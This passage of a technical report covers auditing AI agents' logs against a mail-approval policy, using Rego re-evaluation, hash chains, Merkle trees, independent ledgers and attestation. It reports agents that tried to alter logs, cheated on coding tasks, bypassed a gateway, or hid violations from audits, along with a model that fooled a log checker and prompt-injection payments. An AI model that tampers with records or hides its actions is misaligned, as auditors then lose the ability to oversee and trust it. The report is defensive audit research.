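For STAC the relevant action is the harmful step, and for τ-bench it is a call that changes a record. Such a call appears in 88.7 per cent of the τ-bench runs, and about 59 per cent of those runs have a recognisable approval before it. The other 41 per cent aren't necessarily violations, because the search relied on permission-granting language and may have missed some approvals.

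The comparison supports the claim that agents' records can contain approvals if a person takes part in the run. But τ-bench would not satisfy P-7 either. Its approvals are sentences a user typed into the chat, and none of its 26 tools records an approval. An auditor would have to interpret each sentence to decide which change it covered, whereas a grant specifies the recipient and the file.

#### Fewer fields, fewer rules

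Kekatos and colleagues then measured what each field contributes. They took the rule about payments in AgentDojo's banking tasks, started with a log that showed only the action type, and added fields one level at a time.

| Fields in the log | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Type of action | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Adds the recipient's identity | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Adds where that identity came from | 70.0% | 24.0% |
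| Adds the approval's identifier | Can't check: no approvals in 1,545 runs | Can't check |
| Adds time, and the state before and after | Can't check: no timestamps | Can't check |

The recipient's identity matters because an attack and an honest task can consist of the same calls. In one pair of runs, the agent reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the honest run, it pays a supplier whose account number appears in the transaction history, while in the attack it pays an account that appears only in an email. A rule that flags payments to unknown accounts can distinguish the two runs, but a rule that checks only the last call can't.

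The fall from 44 to 24 per cent rests on only 25 harmless runs, so it amounts to 11 false alarms against 6. Pooling 700 harmless banking runs from many models gives firmer evidence, since the stricter rule removed 75 false alarms. (It could not have added any, because it flags only payments that the broader rule also flags.)

Recording where an identity came from matters when someone plants false text in what the agent reads, though it changes neither rate on ordinary logs. A checker should therefore trust an identity only if it was returned by a lookup the agent made.

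Based on these results, Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event: the timestamp, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval identifier, session identifier, state before, state after, and trust domain, which indicates how far to trust the origin of the data. They argue that this adds little overhead because the harness has all twelve when the agent calls a tool.

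The list lacks two fields that an audit of a permission system needs, the policy version and the decision. Kekatos and colleagues didn't need them because they applied their own rules to the calls and had no permission system to check. An auditor of P-7 needs to know which version applied and whether the decision point allowed or refused the call. Without those fields, the auditor could tell that an email broke the rule, but not whether the decision point wrongly allowed it or the email went out despite a refusal. The approval's identifier should also come from the service that issued the approval, since the harness could otherwise fill in the field itself.

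### Running the rule again

If the records contain the right fields, an auditor can check the operator's decisions independently instead of assuming they are correct. The auditor can use a separate program to run each recorded request against a separate copy of the policy, then compare the results with the recorded decisions.

Rego, the language of the widely used policy engine Open Policy Agent, is suitable for this. A simplified version of P-7 for external emails with attachments could look like this:

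```
package p7

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.grant.recipient == input.recipient
    input.grant.file_hash == input.file_hash
    input.grant.approved_at < input.requested_at
}
```

The word "input" refers to the record under examination. All three conditions must hold for the answer to be true, and otherwise the default, false, applies. (A full version would also check that the grant was still valid.)

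For tx-19, the grant and the email have the same recipient, lawyer@example.com, and the same hash, 7d1f…. The person approved the grant at 10:02:11 and the agent made the request at 10:02:14. All three conditions hold, so the engine returns true, which matches the recorded decision to allow the email.

The record for tx-23, the email to the press address, contains no grant, so the rule's conditions fail and the engine returns false, but the email was sent. When the engine's result differs from the original decision, the decision point may have made a mistake, or it may have used another version of the policy or information missing from the record. The auditor has to rule out the last two explanations before reporting an error.

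The engine also returns false for tx-31, which is misleading because the grant may have been in the hour of log that the firm lost. The correct verdict is undecidable. Rego treats a missing field as a failed condition, which is sensible for a system that should refuse uncertain requests, but an auditor who copies the rule unchanged will report violations that may not have happened. The auditor should first set aside any email that lacks the necessary records.

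Rego looks at one document at a time, so somebody has to attach the grant to the email's record before the engine runs. Temporal logic avoids this step, because its formulas can refer to earlier events in the log. In that notation, P-7 is violated whenever

delivered(r, h) ∧ ¬ONCE granted(r, h)

is true, meaning that the gateway delivered file *h* to recipient *r* and no grant for that pair came earlier. A time limit is easy to add. In one test by Kekatos and colleagues, on logs they wrote themselves, the rule required consent within the previous 24 hours. The checker accepted a data export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export at 48 hours.

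Kahani and colleagues wrote one set of data protection rules in three forms: Python code that blocks calls while the agent runs, a Rego file that an auditor can apply to stored logs, and temporal-logic formulas. The rules cover consent, the purpose of data use, unnecessary data collection and requests for erasure. The Python and temporal-logic versions gave the same verdicts on all 400 runs tested, and the Python and Rego versions agreed on all 720. Kekatos and colleagues had a similar result on STAC, where four checkers flagged the same 347 chains. One of the checkers uses an algorithm with a machine-checked proof of correctness.

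This is good evidence that an outside engine can reproduce an operator's decisions exactly when the rule is precise and the fields are present, but weaker evidence that the decisions were right. In both studies, every engine received the same labelled events, so a mistake in the labels would have caused the same error in all of them. Kahani and colleagues also wrote all three versions of their rules, whereas an auditor who translates an operator's written policy into Rego may misunderstand it.

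### Where re-evaluation fails

Before an engine can check a rule about approvals or payments, the log entries that record them must be labelled, and it is easy to label them wrongly. Kekatos and colleagues labelled entries by searching tool names for keywords. The keyword "ack" was meant to find tools that acknowledge a request, but it also matched "Slack" in the names of tools for adding and removing users. As a result, 595 ordinary calls counted as approvals, and each of them suppressed every later alarm in its run. Correcting this raised the share of successful attacks that the rules caught in the Slack tasks from 40.3 to 63.9 per cent.

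Kekatos and colleagues found the mistake in their labels themselves and reported it. In an audit, a similar mistake would make the operator look better than it should, and the auditor would see only a clean result. Checking a sample of labels by hand is a sensible precaution. When Kekatos and colleagues compared their corrected labels with hand-made ones for 54 tools, 47 matched exactly.

Rules about personal data need labels for the contents of messages, which are harder to get right than labels for tools. When Kahani and colleagues deliberately removed 10 per cent of the data labels, such as "email address" or "health", their monitor missed up to 12 per cent of the violations in a category. When they removed half, it missed up to 60 per cent. Adding wrong labels at the 10 per cent rate caused false alarms in up to 16 per cent of harmless conversations. Real software for recognising personal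 data also makes other kinds of mistakes, so these figures only illustrate the problem and can't be used to predict its size.

Log fields cannot show whether an agent broke a rule about meaning, such as a ban on unsafe advice. This is the main reason the five general rules flagged only 23.6 per cent of the unsafe records in R-Judge, along with 16.3 per cent of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involved privacy leaks, misinformation or bad advice, where the sequence of calls looked normal.

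People can also disagree about what a rule requires. Kahani and colleagues used a fixed procedure to decide whether an attack had caused a violation, and compared its results with those of a language model given the relevant articles of the EU's data protection law. The results matched for 88 per cent of 251 violations but only 71 per cent of those about consent. The researchers attribute the difference to genuine ambiguity about when using a support channel for another purpose requires new consent, which running the rule through a second engine can't resolve.

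Some decisions are impossible to reproduce because they depended on something that has since changed, such as the time, a user's role or the number of emails sent that day. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* describes a field that partly solves this by storing the results of functions whose answers can vary, so that someone can replay the decision with those results.

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a vendor's paper about its own authorization software, gives a sample record of a decision to hold an email for human approval. The record contains the policy version and a hash of the system's state at the time. Replaying the request under the same policy and state produces the same decision, while replaying it under a tighter policy or a changed state produces a refusal. The operator also has to keep a copy of the state, because an auditor can use the hash to verify the copy but not to reconstruct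 the state.

If a language model made the decision, as in Claude Code's auto mode, running the model again may give a different answer. Shah and Kathrotia recommend logging the text the model received and its answer. The auditor can then review the reasoning behind one decision, although this doesn't show that the model would decide a similar case the same way.

### What current products log

Two widely used kinds of log show how far an auditor would get with P-7 in practice. According to Anthropic's documentation, Cowork, its agent for general office work, logs an event whenever it makes a permission decision. Besides the attributes common to all events, the event contains the time, a sequence number, the tool's name, the decision (accept or reject) and its source. The source can be, for example, the settings, a hook (a script that the operator adds) or the user, with separate values for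 a user's temporary and permanent choices. These separate values help an auditor tell a fresh approval from one that the user gave long ago.

Open Policy Agent logs both the request and the result. The sample entry in its documentation contains a client's request for permission to read the page "/salary/bob", the result (true), the client's address, the time, an identifier for the decision and the revision of the policy in use.

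| What P-7 needs | Cowork's permission event | Open Policy Agent's decision log | Twelve fields of Kekatos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool or action | Tool name | If the caller included it | Yes |
| Recipient and file | Not among the event's own fields | If the caller included them | Yes |
| Policy version | Not among the event's own fields | Yes | No |
| Decision | Yes | Yes | No |
| Approval | Type of source only | If the caller included it | Identifier |
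| Time | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Open Policy Agent comes closest, because it logs whatever the caller sends. Its decision log holds nearly everything required for P-7 if the firm's gateway includes the recipient, the hash and the grant in each query, but is useless for that rule if the gateway sends only the user's name and the word "email". The operator can also remove or mask sensitive fields, but the log lists which ones. The documented fields cover the decision but not what the caller did next, so the auditor still needs the gateway's record of deliveries.

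Claude Code can export more detailed traces, which link each user prompt to the calls that followed. According to Anthropic, a trace records the time spent waiting for a permission decision separately from the time spent running the tool, and it places a sub-agent's calls under the call that started the sub-agent. An auditor can use this to reconstruct hand-offs. But tracing is off by default, and even when it is on, traces omit prompt text and the details of tool inputs unless the operator changes further settings. If the operator only turns tracing on, an auditor could see that the agent had called an email tool but might not learn who received the email.

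Privacy is a good reason for such defaults, since tool inputs can contain passwords and clients' documents. An operator that has promised to follow P-7 still needs to change the defaults or get the missing fields elsewhere before the emails go out. Recording the tool's output requires another setting, and calls that end in an error produce no output record. The auditor may therefore know least about calls that failed halfway, such as a payment that reached the bank before the connection dropped.

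ISO/IEC 24970 concerns logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European draft, covers logging together with transparency and human oversight. An operator that follows a general standard still has to check its log against its own rules, because a standard for all AI systems can't include every detail that one firm's rules depend on, such as the hash of an email attachment.

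## Whether the records are complete and unaltered

A log entry can have every field that P-7 requires and still be false. An administrator may have changed it after the agent sent the email, or the harness may have recorded the email incorrectly. The harness may also have failed to log another email at all. An auditor can detect later changes with well-understood cryptography, but finding missing entries or entries that were false when written requires a second record that the harness didn't write.

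### Hash chains

A hash chain links log entries so that a change to one of them affects the hashes of all the entries after it. The rule is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

where eᵢ is entry number *i*, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀. Suppose that the agent's log for March contains only three emails. (The hashes here are invented and shortened. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 32 bytes.)

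| Entry | Input to the hash function | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1: tx-19, to the lawyer | h₀ and entry 1 | a41c |
| 2: tx-23, to the press address | a41c and entry 2 | 09be |
| 3: tx-31 | 09be and entry 3 | c7f2 |

If an administrator changes the recipient of tx-23 to the lawyer, the entry no longer hashes to 09be, and an auditor who recalculates the hashes will notice. Deleting tx-23 also breaks the chain, because the hash of tx-31 depends on 09be.

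But an administrator who can write to the log can also recalculate every hash from tx-23 onwards. The rewritten chain might end in 81aa instead of c7f2, and an auditor who sees only the new version will find nothing wrong. Signatures don't prevent this if the firm holds the signing key. The auditor also can't tell from the chain whether someone has removed the latest entries, because the first two entries form a valid chain without the third.

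To prevent this, somebody outside the firm has to keep a checkpoint, which is a copy of the latest hash with the date and the number of entries. An auditor who received c7f2 on 31 March would know that a three-entry log ending in 81aa was not the same log. A checkpoint protects only the entries that came before it. If the firm sends one every midnight, an administrator who learns of the press email when it goes out at 15:40 has more than eight hours to remove its entry from the log.

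### Merkle trees

A hash chain is awkward for checking a single entry. To connect an early entry to the latest hash, an auditor needs data from every later entry. In a log of a million entries, that could be about 32 megabytes, even if the firm built the chain from 32-byte hashes of the entries instead of their full text.

A Merkle tree needs much less. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach, 2009) describes one designed for logs. The logging software hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains. This last hash, called the root, serves as the checkpoint.

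An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. If the log has eight entries and an auditor wants to check the third, the operator supplies the hash of entry 4, the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with these three hashes in turn, and compares the outcome with the root. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries (slightly fewer than 2²⁰) needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

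A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown since an earlier checkpoint. For example, if the auditor holds the root of the first four entries and the log now has eight, the operator supplies the joint hash of entries 5 to 8, and the auditor checks that the two hashes combine to give the new root. Most cases need more hashes, but for a log of a million entries the usual method never needs more than 21, or 672 bytes.

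Neither proof can show that a particular entry is absent from a log. An auditor who wants to confirm that no grant covered tx-23 still has to search the whole log of grants for the relevant period.

### Two versions of the same log

Checkpoints can fail even when outsiders hold them. The firm could keep one log that includes tx-23 and another that doesn't, then give the first to an insurer that already knows about the press email and the second to a customer's auditor. Each reader would get a checkpoint that matched their version, so every hash would verify.

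The insurer and the auditor can discover the trick by comparing checkpoints. If the checkpoints are from different dates, they can ask the firm for a consistency proof, which it can't produce for two logs that disagree about an entry before the earlier date. But they first have to know about each other. It is simpler for the firm to publish every checkpoint in one place that it can't edit afterwards, so that all readers see the same checkpoints.

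### False entries in a valid chain

A hash chain with outside checkpoints gives good evidence of integrity, but it can't ensure that a log is complete, as Zhao and colleagues proved. It also can't ensure that an entry is true. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* by adding a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding-agent harness, and then making aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs, because nobody changed the entries after aider wrote them.

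Some harnesses leave events out of their records even when nobody has altered them. SWE-agent, another coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sends three at once, SWE-agent rejects them all and tells the model to send one. Its saved record leaves out both the model's rejected message and the rejection, so an auditor looking for refused calls would see no sign that anything was missing. Dai and colleagues found gaps of this kind in 19 of 28 runs with the model GPT-5.5. Such gaps were uncommon overall. Of 365 records that the researchers had not altered, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

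They also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three frameworks kept a log that the software only adds to, and one of these included a checksum, but in each case the framework itself was the only writer. The other thirteen kept nothing similar.

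A language model made these judgments, quoting a file and line for each. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave partial credit on the last. People checked some of the study's other judgments about the frameworks, but not these, and agreed with the model slightly less often than the researchers had required in advance. The result is still fairly convincing, because both models would have had to overlook the same feature for it to be wrong. The result covers only software with public source code, which excludes Claude Code. An operator can also add an independent record around a framework that lacks one.

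### Whether readers notice altered records

Dai and colleagues tested whether careful reading can reveal a false record, using records of coding tasks. They made one change to a copy of each of 115 records, removing a message, rewriting one (for example, turning a failed test into a pass) or adding something that never happened. They refined the changes until a strong model, shown both versions side by side, could not pick the altered one more often than chance. Three models and a panel of twenty people then read altered and unaltered records separately.

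| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also wrongly flagged two in five unaltered records. Claude raised few false alarms but missed half of the alterations. The size of the alteration made little difference to Claude's results.

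Missing replies were even harder to find. The researchers asked two of the models directly whether records from aider were faithful. Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 unaltered ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, and 11 of 14 unaltered ones. Claude did much better when aider had added a false sentence, calling all 14 of those records unfaithful. DeepSeek called 11 of those 14 unfaithful, the same number as for the unaltered records, so it could not tell these two groups apart either.

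The records did help the three models identify the fault that the coding agent had worked on. They succeeded in 74 to 91 per cent of runs when they had the record, and in 17 per cent or less when they had only the finished code. But when asked which of their quotations rested on something other than the agent's own words, each model overstated the share by 18 to 55 percentage points. A model given thousands of pages of logs, as in METR and Redwood's work at OpenAI, may therefore describe the events correctly, but the auditor should work out separately who wrote each piece of evidence.

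### A second record outside the harness

Dai and colleagues kept a second record, which they call a ledger, in a place the harness could not write to. Their software logged every request the harness sent to the model and every reply. It also logged every program that started and every file that changed on the agent's machine. The ledger was a hash chain, and a public service timestamped its latest entry.

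A program then compared the ledger with the harness's own record. The harness had left out any message that appeared only in the ledger, and had invented or rewritten any message that appeared only in its own record. Each log format needed a rule of 15 to 26 lines to split it into comparable pieces, and a short list of exceptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself.

The test on 84 runs with GPT-5.5 is the most convincing because the researchers fixed all the rules before the runs began. The program reported 64 of 66 planted alterations. Its search for invented text raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records, and its search for omissions flagged 15 records in which SWE-agent really had dropped the model's calls.

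An earlier test included log formats the researchers had not yet written rules for. The program did almost as well at finding alterations, catching 109 of 115, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records using only the exceptions named in advance. After the researchers read those records and added more exceptions, it flagged one. An auditor with an unfamiliar log format should probably expect many false alarms at first, and should be careful about who writes the exceptions, because an operator could use an overly broad one to hide a real discrepancy.

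Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and asked it to add false text that the program would miss. It failed in all 65 attempts with newly written text but succeeded in all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence from the record. A one-line change then let each message in the ledger account for only one message in the record. This stopped all 50 attempts in the next round but also made the program wrongly flag 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

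In a harder experiment, the harness changed the result of a failed software test to a pass before either the model or the record received it, so the log of messages to the model also showed a pass. But the log of programs showed that the test had ended with an error. This log exposed the change in all 11 runs in which there was a failure to hide, with no false alarms in 14 comparison runs. This is a good reason to record an agent's effects as well as its conversation with the model.

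The study covered five harnesses and fourteen coding tasks of at most seven minutes each. The researchers ran the ledger themselves and assumed that its operator was honest. The final tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so if the harness alters that output, the ledger shows only whether the program that produced it ended with an error. None of the tasks involved approvals or outgoing email, so the detection rates don't apply to the document agent, though the method of comparison does.

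### Matching the agent's log with the gateway's

For the document agent, the gateway's log can serve as the second record. The auditor first limits both logs to the same account, external emails with attachments, and the same period in one time zone, since an email sent late on 31 March in London may have an April date in Tokyo. The auditor then matches entries by their shared identifier or, for entries such as tx-31 that lack one, by recipient, hash and time.

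The table adds invented entries to the March example from Zhao and colleagues. Both logs list five emails, so an auditor who compared only the totals would find nothing wrong.

| Agent's log | Gateway's log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19, to the lawyer | m-7702, same recipient and hash | Match |
| tx-23, to the press address | m-7719, same recipient and hash | Match |
| tx-27, to the lawyer | No entry | Logged but not delivered |
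| tx-31, no shared identifier | m-7754, same recipient, hash and minute | Probable match |
| tx-35, to the lawyer, hash c05e | m-7758, same recipient, hash 88a1 | Different files |
| No entry | m-7760, to an unknown address | Delivered but not logged |

A match shows only that the two logs agree about an email. The auditor still has to look for a grant, and tx-23 has none.

The missing delivery for tx-27 may be harmless, if the gateway rejected the email or the connection failed after the harness wrote its entry. But the gateway may also have lost its entry, or the agent may have used a different mail server. The last possibility is the most serious, because the gateway's log would then not cover all of the agent's email and couldn't support the March claim. The lawyer could help by saying whether the email arrived.

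The two hashes for tx-35 may differ because some software added a footer or converted the file on its way out. Someone may also have swapped the file, or the agent's log may list the wrong file. P-7 requires approval of the file that leaves the firm, so the auditor should look for a grant with the gateway's hash. If the only grant covers c05e, the email broke P-7 on a strict reading, even if an automatic footer caused the mismatch.

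As with the extra email in the original March case, the auditor can't tell from the two logs alone whether the agent or a person sent m-7760. If the company that runs the language model keeps the model's replies, the auditor could search them for a call to the email tool with that recipient. Finding one would be strong evidence that the agent sent the email, but a failed search wouldn't prove that a person did, because a script the agent started earlier could have sent it without a new call.

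One entry in the agent's log may match two deliveries in the gateway's log because the mail system tried twice, or because the email had two recipients and the gateway logs each separately. If the gateway's entry is earlier than the agent's, one of the clocks is probably wrong, and the auditor should correct for this before checking whether the approval came before the email.

### Where independent records can come from

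An independent record helps only with the events that its writer can observe.

| Writer | What its record can show | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Mail gateway | Recipient, attachment hash and time of each delivery | Email sent by another route, and calls that the harness refused |
| Authorization server | Who approved which grant, and when | Whether the agent used the grant, and what the approver understood |
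| Model provider | What the harness sent to the model, and what the model replied | Whether a tool call took effect, and results that never went back to the model |
| Recipient | The email and file that arrived | Emails to anyone else, and whether the agent or a person sent them |

The gateway and the authorization server have the most useful records for P-7, but both belong to the firm, while the model provider and the recipient are outside it. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy was identical to the one in their ledger. This comparison is a strong check on an operator who might rewrite a ledger, but it works only if the provider stores the calls and the auditor can obtain them. It also fails if the firm runs the model on its own machines.

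An auditor can ask a recipient to confirm a suspicious delivery, but if an email isn't in any log, the auditor won't know whom to ask. Recipients may also delete messages or have reasons to deny receiving them.

Agents can bypass a gateway in practice. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested a gateway for tool calls with two agent systems that still had their own built-in tools. The model carried out the sensitive action with a built-in tool and never contacted the gateway. In such a case, the gateway's log could be accurate and unaltered but have no entry for the action that mattered. An auditor who relies on a gateway should therefore read the network settings and list of tools to find out whether the agent could act without going through it.

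Zhao and colleagues recommend that those who write guidance on agents ask each operator to name a second writer for every kind of consequential action and to compare the two records routinely. They would limit the second record to the fields the decision rule needs, which reduces the harm to privacy from keeping personal data twice.

Computer scientists developed a version of this idea for networks well before language-model agents existed. *PeerReview* (2007), by Andreas Haeberlen, Petr Kouznetsov and Peter Druschel, describes a system in which every computer keeps a tamper-evident log of the messages it sends and receives, and sends the others signed checkpoints of that log. If a computer later removes a message or shows different logs to different readers, the others can use its signatures to prove it. Other computers act as witnesses, running a copy of the software on the logged inputs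 and checking that it gives the logged outputs.

Auditors of agents can compare logs but can't rely on replay, at least for the model itself, because a language model may give a different answer to the same input. PeerReview also needs both sides of an exchange to keep records. The lawyer who receives tx-19 has an email but no signed checkpoint of the agent's log, so the firm could remove the entry for tx-19 without contradicting anything it had signed. Adding a signed checkpoint to each outgoing email would fix this, but few recipients would know how to use it.

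### Deleting personal data without breaking the chain

Logs of an agent's emails contain names, addresses and sometimes medical or financial details. The law may require a firm to delete such data on request, but deleting an entry breaks a hash chain just as tampering does.

The gateway that Kodathala describes avoids the conflict by encrypting the sensitive content of its log, including messages and the arguments of tool calls. When someone asks for their data to be deleted, the gateway clears the encrypted content but keeps the rest of the row, so the chain stays unbroken. One way to build such a chain is to include a hash of the encrypted content instead of the content itself:

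hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ ‖ H(cᵢ))

Here mᵢ stands for the details that remain, such as the time and the decision, and cᵢ for the encrypted content. After the firm deletes cᵢ, the hash of cᵢ stays in the log, so an auditor can still recalculate the chain. The hash should not come directly from short, unencrypted data such as an email address, because someone could hash a list of likely addresses and see which one matched.

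After a deletion, the auditor can still confirm when a decision took place and that its row is in its original position. But the recipient and the file are gone, so unless another record contains them, the auditor can no longer check that email against P-7, and its verdict becomes undecidable. The firm could avoid this by having the auditor check each month's emails before any deletions, or by keeping the file's hash and a code for the recipient outside the deleted part. The code might still count as personal data, so the second option needs legal advice.

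A dishonest firm could also use deletion to destroy evidence. If it erased the content of tx-23 and blamed a privacy request, the chain would still verify and the auditor would have no recipient to ask about. The firm should therefore log every deletion as a new entry, with the date, the reason and the person who authorised it, and keep the privacy request where the auditor can read it. Outside checkpoints are still necessary because, as Kodathala acknowledges, a privileged user could otherwise rewrite the whole database undetected.

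### Random audits of agents that can hide evidence

Agents may also try to alter the records. During the July break-in at Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents developed ways to make a command log appear to show different actions. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) notes that some agents tried to modify the local logs even though these were not the authoritative record. In the paper's own experiments on cheating in coding tasks, a recorder that the agents could not access captured every action. The agents' own accounts would have been a poor substitute. Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict between its code and its instructions in 84 per cent of the episodes in which it cheated, while Gemini 3.6 Flash never did.

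Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, use an economic model, not an experiment, to study when random audits would deter an agent that can hide what it did. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and Market Business News notes that Gans and Holden did not test their proposals in a working company network.

In the model, an agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action, and decides how much effort to put into concealment. The company that trains the agent sets the probability of an audit and the size of the penalty. In simplified notation, let *g* be the agent's gain from the violation, *k* the cost of concealing it, *d* the chance that an audit detects it despite the concealment, and *S* the penalty. An audit probability *p* deters the agent if, for every available way of concealing the violation,

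p ≥ (g − k) / (d × S)

An invented example shows how more auditing can lead to fewer detections. Suppose a violation is worth 10 to the agent and the penalty for being caught is 100. An audit detects an unconcealed violation 80 per cent of the time. Hiding the violation reduces the agent's gain by 4 but cuts the detection rate to 10 per cent. If the company audits 5 per cent of runs, the agent does better by not hiding the violation, and the chance of catching it is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4 per cent. If the company audits 20 per cent, the agent still gains from the violation, but only by hiding it, and the chance of catching it falls to 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent. An auditor who saw detections halve might wrongly conclude that the agent had improved.

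With these numbers, the company would have to audit 60 per cent of runs to deter the agent. It could instead raise the penalty to 6,000 and audit only 1 per cent. A company can write any penalty into an agent's training objective, whereas an employer of people is limited by how much a person can lose.

Gans and Holden show that such rare audits can deter every type of agent in their model under three conditions: the evidence survives concealment, the agent can't learn in advance whether an audit is coming, and the penalty can exceed the loss of the reward for the task. If the agent can erase all the evidence and still gain from the violation, *d* is zero and no penalty or audit rate will deter it. The company then has to make concealment harder or the violation less attractive, for example by giving the agent credit for stopping when a task has no authorised solution. If the agent can, with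 some effort, find out whether an audit is coming, audits that are too rare won't deter it, however large the penalty.

They argue that in the July incident, the evidence of the main violation survived the agents' observed attempts to alter it. The other two conditions did not hold. The worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which left them no worse off on a task they couldn't otherwise solve. OpenAI had also fixed its grading method in advance, so the agents stood to gain from finding out how it worked.

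The model depends on the assumption that an agent responds to penalties as its training objective specifies, but Gans and Holden caution that a nominal penalty may not change how an agent ranks its actions. A firm that rents an AI model from another company usually can't set the training objective. The firm can still keep its logs where the agent has no permission to write, and choose which runs to audit only after they have finished. An auditor with read-only access can check both from the firm's settings and records.

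## Whether the policy on file is the one enforced

Even if the gateway didn't enforce P-7 at any point in April, the firm's policy file could be correct and its log could show no violations, as long as the agent attempted nothing that the policy forbids. The policy version in each decision record doesn't prove that the gateway enforced that version, because the gateway's own software writes that field. A programmer could have hard-coded "P-7, version 3" into the logging code, so that it appeared in every entry whatever rules the gateway applied.

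The auditor therefore needs evidence about the software that made the decisions, and most of that evidence has to date from April.

### The reference monitor

The usual standard for software that enforces permissions comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson assumed that some users would be malicious and could write their own programs. An agent that runs scripts and reads strangers' emails poses much the same threat.

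A mechanism of this kind has to meet three requirements, and an auditor can look for written evidence of each.

| Requirement | What the auditor can read |
|---|---|
| The system always invokes it | Network rules, the credentials that the mail system accepts, and the code that runs before each delivery |
| Nobody can tamper with it | The accounts that can change the gateway's code, settings or policy, and the record of their changes |
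| It is small enough to analyse and test completely | The source code of the check, the other software it depends on, and any analysis of either |

Anderson explains that if the check doesn't apply to certain programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two requirements themselves. If the firm lets a backup script send mail without going through the gateway, the auditor has to review that script as carefully as the gateway. (The METR and Redwood pilot found a similar gap in OpenAI's monitoring, which left out some of the company's agent traffic.)

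The study's own example failed all three requirements. On a Honeywell computer of the time, the hardware kept each program inside its own area of memory. But programs read and wrote files by calling the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with that restriction suspended. GCOS III didn't qualify as the reference monitor either, because with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely, and testers had broken into it several times. An agent's harness can fail in the same way if it checks every call to the email tool but lets the agent run any script.

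The size requirement is probably the hardest to meet today. P-7 takes only a few lines of Rego, but the auditor must also consider the engine that evaluates them and the gateway that acts on the result. A language model that approves calls, as in Claude Code's auto mode, can't meet the requirement because nobody knows how to analyse its response to every possible input. This is true however low its measured error rate is.

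### From source code to running policy

An auditor reads source code, but the gateway runs a file compiled from it. Several steps lie between the reviewed code and a decision about an email, and each can go wrong by accident or on purpose.

| Step | Useful evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code to built file | An independent build with the same hash | The reviewed code produces this file | A trap door in a compiler that both builds used |
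| Built file to deployed file | Matching hashes, and the build server's signature | Nobody changed the file after the build | Whether the gateway ran this file in April |
| Deployed file to running process | A remote attestation | The machine loaded this program | What the program did afterwards, and which policy it read |
| Running process to policy | A hash of the loaded policy in each decision record | Which text the program loaded, if the program is the reviewed one | Whether the program enforced the answer or only logged it |

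A signature shows only who vouched for a file. If an attacker adds a trap door before the build, the build server's signature on the result is still valid. Anderson wanted compilers to be certified free of trap doors or their output to be checked independently. Rebuilding the program on a machine the firm doesn't control is a modest version of the second option. It works only if the build is repeatable, and many builds aren't, because the compiler inserts the time or a folder name into the file, which changes its hash.

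The auditor also has to ask who computed the hash of the deployed file. If an administrator ran the command and emailed the result, the auditor has to trust the administrator's report. An auditor with an account on the server can run the command personally, but the firm still controls the operating system that supplies the file.

Even if the program file is correct, the running program may differ from it. A process that started before someone replaced the file keeps running the old version, so the auditor should compare the process's start time with the time the file changed. An administrator may also have started the program with an option that turns off the check. The policy in use is even harder to identify, because a gateway can load it from another server and reload it without restarting. In that case, the auditor can't tell from a hash of the program which version of the policy it applied.

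### Remote attestation

All these checks except remote attestation rely on software that the firm controls to report on itself. Remote attestation moves that job to hardware that the firm's administrators can't easily alter. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues set out a general design in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The machine being examined is the attester, a verifier appraises its evidence, and a relying party uses the result. An auditor could be both the verifier and the relying party.

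For the firm's gateway, the procedure could work like this.

1. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before running it. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, the bootloader hashes the core of the operating system, and that can hash the gateway program.
2. The auditor sends a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
3. The hardware signs the hashes and the nonce with a key that the firm can't extract.
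4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with reference values, which are the hashes of the approved software.

An altered bootloader could report a false hash of itself, so the layer below records the hash before the bootloader runs, in a place that the bootloader can't change.

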